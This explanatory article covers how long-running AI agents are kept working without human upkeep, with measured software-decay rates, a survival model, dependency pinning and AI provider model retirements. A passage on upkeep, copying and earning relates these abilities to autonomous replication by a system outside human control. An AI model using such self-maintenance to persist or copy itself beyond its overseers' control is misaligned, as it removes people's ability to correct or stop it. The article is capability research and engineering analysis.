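# Self-maintenance and repair of long-running AI agents without human upkeep

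## What an AI agent needs in order to keep running

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Many agents do one job and stop. Others keep running to answer mail or watch a server, so something has to keep them in working order.

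Most software depends on people to restart it, fix it, renew its logins and pay its bills. This work is called upkeep, and it includes whatever keeps an agent running as faults occur and its surroundings change. A fault is any event that stops or degrades the agent unless something corrects it. An agent runs unattended when no person does any upkeep, so any upkeep comes from the agent itself or from other software around it. Upkeep done this way is called self-maintenance.

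### The parts of the stack

To run, an agent needs a model, a harness, a memory, a host machine, and a set of accounts and credentials, which together make up its agent stack.

The model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can run on the computers of a company that sells access over the internet through a programming interface (API), in which case the agent depends on that company and on its bills being paid. If the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, it can instead run on the operator's own hardware, which must be powerful enough to run it.

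The harness is the ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds back the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the thing that turns a stateless text-completion engine into an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts the relation as an equation, agent = model + harness, and counts as harness "every piece of code, configuration, and execution logic that is not the model itself". That sweeps in the file system and the browser too. For questions of upkeep it is better to keep the program apart from the machine under it, because they break in different ways. *When Agents Fail* (2026) has a more detailed account, in which the harness does six jobs:

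- It turns raw feedback from the outside world into something the model can use.
- It picks the instructions, history and notes that go into each call.
- It controls the run, including retries, recovery and stopping.
- It translates the model's proposals into real operations.
- It saves memory and files.
- It enforces permissions, budgets and checks.

Retries and recovery are on that list, so even a plain harness does a little upkeep.

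Memory is what the harness writes to disk and loads again later. The running example here is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program released in November 2025 that people install on their own machines, because its documentation describes unusually openly how it works. OpenClaw stores its memory in plain text files. Its *Memory overview* lists a long-term file of lasting facts and decisions, dated daily notes, and an optional profile of the user, and states that there is no hidden state beyond what is saved to disk. Pirch and colleagues divide an agent's stored data into persistent and ephemeral state. Persistent state, which includes the agent's personality files, tools, credentials and permissions, survives across interactions and shapes future behaviour. Ephemeral state, which includes the queue of pending tasks, session history, tool outputs and logs, can be lost without stopping the agent,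 although losing the queue means losing some unfinished work. If the persistent files are lost, the program can still start normally but lack the information about whose agent it is or how to log in.

The host machine supplies power, disk space, an operating system and a network connection. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook*, one always-on process on the host handles routing and all the message channels. The runbook recommends running that process under a supervisor, a program that monitors it and restarts it when it fails.

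An agent also needs accounts and credentials, which are easy to overlook. Pirch and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent needs a key for the model provider and credentials for each service it acts on, such as mail and calendars. A person opened most of these accounts and often pays for them with their own bank card.

### One ordinary day

Suppose a small shop runs an OpenClaw agent on a computer under the counter, with a rented model, to look after its orders mailbox.

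A long-running agent keeps taking turns even when it has nothing to do, because a timer in its harness, called the heartbeat, starts a turn at a fixed interval. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login. Each time, the harness tells the model to read a short checklist file and follow it. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discards. At the 30-minute default, that is 48 turns a day, and they cost money because providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A turn that carries the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. Depending on one setting, an idle agent therefore uses either about 4.8 million tokens a day or about 100,000 to 240,000.

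A customer writes to ask where her parcel is. The gateway checks whether she is allowed to message the agent. The harness then combines the session history, relevant notes and tool descriptions into a prompt and calls the model, which returns a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps, and then the reply goes out. The exchange needed every part of the stack to work, including the model provider, the mailbox login and the disk.

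By the afternoon the conversation has grown too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness summarises the conversation, a step called compaction. Just before this, it runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save important facts to the daily note. Compaction goes ahead even if saving fails, so the agent can lose a fact without any visible sign of a problem.

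If the OpenClaw process crashes on Linux, the supervisor restarts it after five seconds when set up with the runbook's configuration. OpenClaw stores the times of its periodic checks in session state, so the schedule survives the restart. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar design for an agent called Hermes, whose heartbeats resume after a restart and whose separate scheduler keeps its jobs. OpenClaw also runs a recurring job called dreaming, which scores recent notes and promotes a few to the long-term memory file.

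By default, OpenClaw suppresses all-clear acknowledgements and doesn't send heartbeat output to any outside channel. The shopkeeper therefore can't tell an agent with nothing to report from one that has stopped running until a customer complains.

The agent recovered from a crash and a full context window without human help, but it relied on things a person had set up beforehand. Someone had installed the service and, on Linux, turned on the option that keeps it running after logout. Someone had also opened the mailbox and given the provider a card number. None of this had to be redone that day.

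### Kinds of maintenance

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764 sorts software maintenance into four kinds, and IEEE's *Software maintenance* explains each one.

Corrective maintenance fixes faults that turn up after release. If the shop's agent misreads the dates on one courier's tracking page and tells customers the wrong day, changing the code that reads the page is corrective maintenance.

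Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable as its environment changes. IEEE's examples include operating system upgrades and changes to external APIs. If the courier renames a field in its tracking service, the agent's lookup tool fails even though nobody has changed the tool. Engineers call this software decay, and the next section gives measured rates for it.

Preventive maintenance repairs latent faults before they cause trouble. For example, when OpenClaw's long-term memory file exceeds its size limit, the program keeps the full file on disk but loads only a truncated copy into the model's context. Moving old detail into the daily notes before the file reaches the limit prevents this truncation.

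Perfective maintenance improves the product beyond its original specification, for example by teaching the shop's agent to handle refunds.

These kinds of maintenance overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. They warn that such assumptions about a model's limits go stale as models improve. Removing an outdated workaround is perfective maintenance if the agent would have kept running without the change, and adaptive if the old model is gone and the harness works poorly with the new one.

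An unattended agent can skip perfective work, since an agent that answers mail can keep doing so without learning to process refunds. It must do adaptive work, because other people decide when its environment changes. Corrective work is necessary only for defects that the agent's daily routine triggers, so a bug in an unused feature can remain for years. Preventive work is optional on any given day, but skipping it leads to more faults later.

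George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* gives the textbook breakdown of maintenance work: 50% perfective, 25% adaptive, 21% corrective and 4% preventive. On those figures, an unattended agent could skip the perfective half. But the figures go back to studies from the early 1980s, and the overview itself advises treating them with caution. An agent also depends on far more services run by other people than a business program did in 1980, so its adaptive share is probably well above 25%.

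Maintenance in this sense is also narrower than upkeep. According to its abstract, the current standard (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) excludes the operation of software, including backup, recovery and system administration, which operators normally handle. An unattended agent has no operator, so it has to perform those functions itself as well as the compulsory maintenance. It also has to handle renewals and payments, which do not appear in the four categories either.

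### Upkeep, copying and earning

Upkeep, or keeping an existing instance of an agent in working order, is often discussed together with copying and earning. Copying means setting up another running instance on another machine, and earning means bringing in money. An agent can have any one of these abilities without the others. The shop's agent needs upkeep but not copying or earning.

The habit of grouping these abilities goes back to the evaluation group METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things without help: make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install the system's own weights and harness on new machines and improve them, and recognise when a strategy fails and switch to another. The definition explicitly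 includes earning and copying but not upkeep, although switching away from a failing strategy overlaps with it. The closest of the twelve test tasks to upkeep was writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its virtual machine restarts. Anthropic's version did mention survival. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes the company as wanting to know whether a model could make progress towards, among other things, "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention".

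The three abilities belong together because a system outside human control would have nobody else to provide them. It would have to find the money for its own computing. Each instance would last only as long as it could maintain itself, and copying would be the way to replace the ones that failed. The abilities can partly substitute for each other. Money can buy a better host or hire a technician, and frequent copying can make up for poor repair as long as the copies don't all fail at once. Kinniment and colleagues ask readers to consider what such a system could do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The years of runtime depend on upkeep, which their definition leaves mostly implicit.

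### How long an unattended agent lasts

A small model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Faults arrive at random at an average rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), say one a week. The system corrects a share c of them without human help; that share is its repair coverage. The faults that get past it therefore arrive at the rate λ(1 − c). An unattended agent stops at the first of these, because nobody comes to fix it. When events arrive at random at a constant rate, the average wait for the first one is one divided by the rate, so

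mean survival = 1 / (λ(1 − c))

and the chance that the agent is still running after a time t is e^(−λ(1 − c)t), where e is about 2.718. With one fault a week:

| Repair coverage c | Mean survival | Chance of lasting 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | practically nil |
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | about 7% |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | about 27% |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | about 77% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 weeks | about 97% |

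The fault rate of one a week is illustrative, not measured, but the relationship between coverage and lifetime holds at other rates. At one fault a week, an agent that repairs 90% of its faults has about one chance in fourteen of lasting half a year. Half of all such agents stop within about seven weeks, which is sooner than the mean. Reaching 26 weeks with 90% probability requires coverage of about 99.6%. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% multiplies mean lifetime by ten, the same gain as cutting the number of faults to a tenth. For attended agents, the formula gives the average time between occasions when a person has to step in.

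The model rests on three assumptions, and real agents strain each of them.

The formula assumes a constant fault rate. But logins expire on set dates, and code that nobody updates becomes less compatible with the systems around it every month, so an old installation may well meet more faults than a new one. If so, the formula's estimates for long runs are too optimistic.

The assumption that faults are independent of each other and of the means of repair fails badly when the model provider has an outage. The heartbeat, the replies and the saving of notes all stop together, and the agent can no longer diagnose anything, so only the harness and the supervisor can respond. Groups of agents that share a provider have the same problem on a larger scale.

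The survival formula assumes that repairs do no harm. If a share r of successful repairs each introduce one new fault, mean survival is multiplied by (1 − cr), where c is coverage. At 99% coverage, mean survival falls from 100 weeks to about 90 if one successful repair in ten introduces a fault, and to about 50 if one in two does. By this arithmetic, an agent can tolerate occasional faulty repairs, provided that each new fault is detected and gets its own chance of repair. The formula does not account for damage that goes unnoticed.

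A single value of c also hides differences between kinds of fault. If the shop's agent cannot fix an expired bank card, and the card fails at random about once a year, the agent's mean survival cannot exceed about a year, however well it repairs other faults.

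## How code and dependencies stop working when nobody maintains them

The courier's renamed field was one example of software decay, and an agent's code can decay in many other ways. The harness relies on packages, which are libraries written by other people and downloaded and installed by a program called a package manager. Most packages need other packages. Nanni, Malka and colleagues note in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) that third-party code often makes up more than half of an Android app. Each package has its own maintainers, who release new versions, withdraw old ones and sometimes stop maintaining it, usually without knowing who depends on it.

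### How unchanged code breaks

Most of the measurements come from Docker, a tool that packs a program and the system files and libraries it needs into a container image, a fixed snapshot that people can copy to another machine and run. A text file called a Dockerfile gives the steps for building the image. It normally names a base image, such as a small Linux system, and then lists the packages to install on top. Many of these steps fetch something from the internet.

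Code can stop working when a package it depends on is no longer available. *Shipwright* (Henkel, Silva and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Dockerfile that starts from the latest Ubuntu Linux and installs python-pip, which belongs to Python 2. This worked while "latest" meant Ubuntu 18.04 or earlier, but newer Ubuntu images have no Python 2, so the same two lines now fail.

A build can also fail when its base image keeps the same packages but changes the rules for installing them. *Dockerfile Flakiness* (Shabani, Alian and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dockerfile that used the latest Alpine Linux and installed Python packages system-wide. The build began to fail after Alpine adopted a Python standard that blocks such installs to protect the parts of the operating system that use Python. The fix was two lines that create a separate environment for the packages.

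Version clashes also cause failures. In another case from Shabani and colleagues, the developer had fixed the base image at an old release of Go, whose compiler could no longer handle the packages the recipe downloaded. Files that a recipe needs can also become unavailable. One recipe failed permanently when npm.taobao.org, the host of a file it downloaded, disappeared.

The courier's renamed field is a different case, because nothing on the agent's own machine is missing or out of date. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, count online APIs among the parts of a program's environment that can change. API changes are probably the largest risk for an agent whose work consists of calling mail, calendar and tracking services, and the rebuild experiments below do not measure that risk.

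### Frozen programs and rebuilt ones

An installed program has its own copies of most of what it needs, so a package the agent installed in January still works if its maintainer withdraws it in March. As long as nobody changes the program's files and the machine keeps working, withdrawn packages, moved base images, version clashes and dead download links won't break it. Changes to remote interfaces still can, as can expiring logins, which a later section covers.

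Rebuilding a program exposes it to everything that has changed since the last build. A rebuild may be needed because a disk died, the operating system was upgraded, or a new tool needs a newer version of a shared package. In an unattended agent, breaks accumulate for months without any symptom, then all surface together when something else has already gone wrong.

Keeping a copy of the built image avoids the rebuild, but the copy has to be somewhere safe. Developers often upload their images to an online registry. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, traced 3,620 images that automated builds had uploaded in 2023, and less than two years later they could retrieve only 1,541 (43%). The loss did not surprise them, since people routinely delete old images. A copy on a second disk under the shop's counter would probably be safer. Even that copy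 may not run on a replacement computer, because an image is usually tied to one type of processor.

### Rebuilding old Docker images

Malka and colleagues tested 5,298 automated Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. They selected the builds from a public collection of logs, keeping those that used Docker's standard build step and excluding any that depended on something the team could not recreate, such as a secret key. They rebuilt each one from the same source code with the same settings in a fresh virtual machine, and retried any that failed for a temporary reason such as a full disk. Only 3,836 (72%) still built. Missing base images caused 43 of the 1,462 failures.

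A successful build also doesn't guarantee that the software is unchanged. The team could compare the packages in the 2023 original and the rebuilt copy for 1,096 images, and only 70 pairs matched exactly. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages differed in version. In 690 of the 1,096, at least one package had been added, removed or moved to a new major version, a type of release in which developers commonly make changes that break compatibility. An agent rebuilt from an old recipe may therefore start normally and malfunction later.

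Carefully written Dockerfiles seem more likely to keep working. When the team rebuilt 121 Dockerfiles of the same age from Docker's official library, which experts maintain, 106 (88%) still worked.

Shabani and colleagues followed a set of projects over time instead of checking once at the end. They first tried to build 18,055 GitHub projects and set aside the 9,923 that failed, so their sample consists of Dockerfiles in good order at the start. They then rebuilt the remaining 8,132 roughly weekly, 32 times in all, from April to December 2023. With the Dockerfile unchanged, 798 of them (9.81%) failed at some point. After removing near-duplicate error messages, the team sorted 974 distinct failures by cause:

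| Cause | Share of failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 61.3% | A package or base image has gone, or two versions clash |
| Connections to servers | 20.1% | A download host is down or too slow |
| Security and authentication | 5.2% | A signing key is invalid, or an encryption method is outdated |
| Package manager | 5.0% | Its cache is corrupted |
| Environment | 3.7% | The base image forbids system-wide installs |
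| File system | under 1% | The folder layout of the base image has changed |
| Unclassified | 3.9% | The log is too complex or gives no reason |

The 9.81% leaves out some failures that an agent would have met. The team excluded outages of Docker's own servers and failures inside the projects' own code, since neither comes from the Dockerfile. But many of the failures it did count were temporary. When the team returned to the 798 Dockerfiles to work on automatic repair, 354 no longer failed, because the cause had gone away. A program that tried again later would have got past those.

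### From a rebuild rate to a yearly hazard

The survival formula in the previous section needs a fault rate, and these experiments can supply one. The hazard is the rate at which items that still work fail, here per year. If the hazard h is constant, the share still working after t years is e^(−ht). Turned round, this gives

h = −ln(share still working) / t

Of 5,298 Docker rebuilds, 3,836 succeeded, a share of 0.724. The yearly hazard is −ln(0.724) / t = 0.323 / t, where t is the age of the builds in years. The builds were a little under two years old, which gives a hazard of 0.16 with t = 2 and 0.18 with t = 1.8. At that rate, about 15% of the Dockerfiles that still work stop building each year, and half have stopped after roughly four years.

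The weekly rebuilds had a failure share of 9.81% over nine months. This corresponds to a lower hazard of 0.14 a year, or a little over half that if only lasting failures count. But the sample had already lost the projects most likely to break, since it included only projects from mid-2020 or earlier that built successfully in 2023.

The projects that failed that entry test allow a rough check. Shabani and colleagues took their projects from the collection that Henkel and colleagues assembled in 2020. In the earlier study 26.3% of the Dockerfiles failed to build, compared with 55% in 2023. A fall in the working share from 74% to 45% over about 2.8 years implies a hazard of about 0.17 per year, which is within the range of the Docker rebuilds. The agreement may be partly luck, because the teams ran their builds on different set-ups and Shabani and colleagues used the newest version of each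 project, so some of their Dockerfiles had been repaired in between.

These calculations assume that the hazard stays constant as code ages. The best series for testing that assumption comes from GNU Guix, a tool that builds software from source code. Every Guix package definition records the source's download address and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, tried to download every source file named in five past Guix releases from its original address. The last column is calculated from their figures, taking January 2024 as the test date.

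| Guix release | Age at the test | Sources | Still available | Average loss rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1.1 years | 20,184 | 96.4% | 3.4% |
| May 2021 | 2.7 years | 15,520 | 95.7% | 1.6% |
| November 2020 | 3.2 years | 13,609 | 95.0% | 1.6% |
| April 2020 | 3.8 years | 11,659 | 92.4% | 2.1% |
| May 2019 | 4.7 years | 8,794 | 91.5% | 1.9% |

The last column varies between releases, whereas a constant hazard would give the same number in every row. At the newest release's loss rate, the oldest would have kept only about 85% of its sources. One likely reason is that the sources differ in quality. Files on short-lived personal pages vanish early and those on reliable hosts remain, so the average loss rate falls even if no single file becomes safer with age. The five releases also contain different sets of packages, so the series doesn't follow one population through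 time. A constant hazard is good enough for a rough estimate over a year or two, but 0.17 is not suitable for projecting a decade ahead.

On this evidence, download links do not fail faster as they age, which goes against the previous section's guess that older installations meet more faults. But a build needs all of its parts, so one missing file can stop many packages from building. Courtès and colleagues give the example of a missing source file for a version of the Java toolkit OpenJDK, which meant the loss of that package and the 184 others that depended on it.

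Java projects that go longer without updates seem more likely to fail to build. In *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability*, Sulír and Porubän (2016) ran the standard build command on 7,264 open-source projects. Of these, 38.05% failed, and dependency problems caused 39.2% of the failures. The failing projects had gone a median of 312 days without an update, compared with 174 days for the others. This is only an association, and build failures may partly explain the lack of updates, since people tend to abandon projects that no longer work.

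### Running old code, and what that says about agents

The Docker and Java experiments tested whether a build finishes. Researchers who also ran old code got much worse results. Saju and colleagues took 296 projects in the statistical language R from a public research repository. Files from 32 of them were inaccessible, and 98.8% of the rest had no list of the packages they needed. The team wrote software to work out the missing lists, built an environment for each project and ran 460 scripts, of which 119 (25.87%) finished without error. They also cite two studies of Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, in which 24% and 11.6% ran without error. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce by hand 19 notebooks from papers that *Nature* published in 2024 and fully succeeded with two. Eleven failed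 because data files were missing, and four because of imports or dependencies.

These figures are poor measures of decay, because nobody had checked that the code ever worked away from its author's computer. A script that reads a file from a folder on the author's laptop, for example, never worked for anyone else. The figures are still relevant to agents, which write scripts for themselves on one machine as they work. A script with no record of its packages or file locations will probably fail when the agent moves to a new machine. The Docker hazard doesn't include this kind of failure.

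None of these samples includes a running agent, so applying their numbers to one is a guess. Suppose the shop's agent uses ten tools, each with its own Dockerfile and a hazard of 0.17 a year, and rebuilds them often enough to find each break soon after it happens. That adds 1.7 faults a year to the total fault rate λ. If the agent repaired none of them, the first would stop it after about seven months on average. With a repair coverage of 90%, it would run for about six years on average before one of these faults stopped it. If the tools share a base image, several may break together.

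The true rate could be higher because remote interfaces change without any rebuild, and a build can succeed with altered packages that cause trouble later. An agent also calls many of its services dozens of times a day, so it encounters short outages that a weekly test would miss. The rate could also be lower, because an agent that leaves its software frozen may go a year without a rebuild, and many server failures pass on their own. The sampled projects are also weak evidence about well-kept software, as the result for Docker's official library suggests. Malka and colleagues do not claim that their percentages would hold for other collections of Dockerfiles.

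### Pinning against updating

The usual defence against software decay is pinning, which means holding a dependency at an exact version. In the python-pip example, replacing "latest" with "18.04" makes the build work again, and Henkel and colleagues list this as one of two repairs. Pinning also helps with security in one respect, because a program pinned to an old version does not pick up a malicious new version published by an attacker who has taken over the package.

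Partial pinning offers limited protection. Malka and colleagues tested whether Dockerfiles that followed common advice, much of it about pinning, rebuilt more often. They found a statistically detectable effect, but the advice as a whole explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built. The Go example from the Shabani study suggests why, since its developer had pinned the base image but the packages still clashed with it. Indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages bring in, pose a similar problem. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, argues that pinning one's own direct dependencies may do little against malicious updates. It estimates that pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen important packages would cut the average spread of such updates across npm by nearly 30%.

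Builds keep working far longer when their whole environment is pinned. Nix, a package manager much like Guix, pins everything a build uses, down to the compiler. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection, dating from 2017 to 2023, and over 99% still built. For the oldest snapshot, about seven years old at the time, this implies a hazard below 0.0015 a year, roughly a hundredth of the Docker figure.

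The result depended on a cache, maintained by the Nix community, that supplied the source code and all the dependencies of each package, so files that had disappeared elsewhere could not affect the test. The Android study by Nanni and colleagues had less protection against missing files. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that the F-Droid app store had earlier confirmed as exactly reproducible. About 83% still built, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of the apps that did build, 94% were bit-for-bit identical to the original. Pinning a dependency records which version to use, but someone still has to keep a copy of that version.

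When a source file's original address fails, Guix downloads the file from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. By January 2024 the archive held about 94% of the source files that Guix then used. Guix also checks each file against the hash in its package definition and stops the build if someone has quietly replaced the file. In the oldest release, 1% of the sources had been replaced this way. A stopped build is still a fault for an unattended agent, but it is safer than running unknown code.

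The main drawback of pinning is that it also stops fixes from arriving. A security hole in the pinned version remains until somebody updates the pin, which is risky for an agent that reads mail from strangers. Malka and colleagues reviewed 60 publications on the use of Docker and found contradictory advice on pinning. Some authors recommend exact pins, while others prefer labels that follow a major release and still receive updates. A compromise is to pin everything and use a tool that regularly proposes newer versions.

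Delaying updates also makes the eventual upgrade larger. In the Go example, repairing the build meant moving to a newer base image, which handled programs differently, so the recipe needed a second change. An agent that skips two years of updates may face many such changes at once, with no easy way to tell which one broke the program. Small, frequent updates make faults easier to diagnose but create more opportunities for them. Keeping the old image running while testing the new one removes much of the risk, provided the agent has a test that would detect the difference.

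Sometimes there is no newer version to install. In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) distinguish resolvable lag, where a newer version exists but has not been installed, from terminal lag, where the maintainers have abandoned the package. Comparing the installed version with the latest one cannot detect terminal lag, because an abandoned package's last release remains the latest version. They scored 11,047 Debian Linux packages on signs of active maintenance. Of the packages that looked low-risk by version number alone, 62.2% became high-risk on the new score, with an average of 2,019 days, or five and a half years, since the last change to their code. The paper acknowledges that some of those packages may be finished. But if a serious security flaw turns up in one that isn't, an agent that installs every update will still have the flaw, and its remaining options are to patch the code itself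 or replace the package.

Pinning also covers only software on the operator's own machine. The shop can keep an old copy of a library indefinitely, but it can't pin the courier's tracking service or a rented model that the provider decides to retire.

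## Provider APIs and self-hosted weights as the source of the model

An agent that uses a model through an API loses access when the provider stops serving that model, and providers regularly retire models. Running open weights on the operator's own hardware lets the agent keep the same model indefinitely, but someone has to maintain the hardware.

### How long a rented model lasts

A provider usually deprecates a model first, announcing an end date while the model still works, and retires it later. Anthropic does this to free capacity for new releases, according to its *Model deprecations*. The next table compares the notice that Anthropic and OpenAI promise with the policy in Google's *Gemini deprecations*. The Google examples come from the company's developer release notes.

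| Provider | Promised minimum notice | Actual notice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Google | No fixed minimum, only "advance notice" | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

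OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models, so it either counts that version as a specialised variant or allows other exceptions. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice in 2025, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

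Google's dates have also moved. In June 2026 it gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September it said the 2.5 models would stay available until further notice, but only to customers who had already used them. By mid-November, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model on 1 December.

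The time from release to retirement also varies widely. The release months below for Claude and GPT models come from the dates in the models' names, which can differ from the launch dates by days or weeks.

| Model | Released | End of service | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
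| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026, rerouted | 17 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 8 October 2026, rerouted | under 5 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 9 March 2026, rerouted | under 4 months |
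| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026, rerouted | 8 weeks |

An agent gets a model's full lifetime only if it adopts the model on its release day. Someone who set up the shop's agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2026, when Anthropic still listed the model as active, would have had about two months of use. Anthropic sets an earliest retirement date for each newer model, a year after release for most of them.

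The survival formula from the first section does not suit model retirements, because they have fixed dates. The agent's chance of getting through them depends on how many forced moves fall within the run and how likely it is to survive each one. If each model lasts 14 months, an agent that always moves to a newly released model faces two moves in three years. With a 90% chance of surviving each move, it has an 81% chance of surviving both. With a 50% chance, that falls to 25%.

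Knowing a model's shutdown date in advance also allows time to prepare. Providers email the account holder, but if the shopkeeper opened the account with a private address, an agent that reads only the orders mailbox never sees the warning. OpenAI's API can return a list of models, some with shutdown dates, and an ordinary script can check that list every week without calling a model.

### What breaks when the model changes

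When Anthropic retires a model, its API returns a "not found" error for every request to that model. An agent running on that model then has no model to diagnose the failure, and restarting the program only repeats the failed request. The harness can switch to a second model if someone listed one in its settings beforehand. Otherwise the agent has to switch to another model before the old one is retired.

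Google often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one. The agent keeps running, but it may behave differently and cost more, with no change in its own files to explain why. Google also offers names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which it pointed at a new model in January 2026 and again in May. An agent that uses such a name doesn't have to switch when a model is retired, but it is exposed to unplanned changes in behaviour. Choosing between a specific model and a "latest" name is like choosing between pinned and updated packages, except that a pinned model eventually becomes unavailable.

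A new model can reject settings that the old one accepted. Temperature, for example, is a common setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default. If an agent with a custom temperature moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Anthropic's recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, every call would fail. Deleting one line would fix this, but the agent could not use the new model to do it. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" level of reasoning effort, which the replacements for its smaller versions do not support, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

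Tool calls are more fragile, because the harness must recognise the exact form of each call. On GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, tool calling works only through OpenAI's newer Responses API, so a harness written for the older interface needs new code. In September 2026 Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity Agent, a ready-made agent that developers can call from their own programs, with one whose file tools had new names and arguments. The old version wrote a file by sending a path and the complete new text, while the new one edits a file by sending line numbers and the text to put there. A harness that carried out the old version's requests on its own machine would not recognise the new ones. Developers who read only the agent's final answer only had to change the version name. Google shut the old version down 18 days after releasing the new one.

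The format of replies can change too, even when the model stays the same. On 6 May 2026 Google announced that one of its APIs would return results in a field called "steps" instead of "outputs", and that it would remove the old format on 8 June. A harness that nobody updated within those 33 days would look for the model's answer in the wrong field.

Prompts can stop working without any error when the model changes, because people write them around the habits of a particular model. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents built on different models pursue goals together. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, reports that its Gemini agents needed extra written instructions, such as never making more than one tool call in a response, to prevent recurring mistakes. Another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, cannot process images, so it works through text commands and sometimes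 asks other agents for help with graphical programs. These models run at the same time, so their differences are only indirect evidence about upgrades, but an agent that changes provider faces the same differences. OpenClaw's heartbeat has a similar weakness. If a new model adds a friendly sentence to the fixed all-clear reply, it might start sending unwanted messages.

Costs can also change. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1.00 per million input tokens, compared with $0.25 for GPT-5 mini, and its output price is two and a half times as high. An idle agent using 4.8 million input tokens a day would see its 30-day input bill rise from $36 to $144. If the shopkeeper had capped spending at $50 a month, the agent would stop after about ten days. TecAdmin suggests trying GPT-6 Luna first for high-volume work. At $0.10 per million input tokens, the same input would cost about $14.

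OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. An agent could do this itself if it had kept past requests with known good answers. OpenAI also offers instructions that let Codex, its coding agent, migrate a project to the recommended model.

### When a provider ends access by choice

A provider can also stop serving one customer while keeping the model available to everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported in June on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, whose coding tool gave developers access to models from several providers. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February and wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

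On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives the proposed shutoff date as 12 November, 76 days later, which OpenAI called the maximum notice under the contract. OpenAI would supply no future models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, given earlier breaches by Musk's companies. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

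OpenAI later extended access past the November date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept its OpenAI models and gained the GPT-6 family, under stronger rules on their use.

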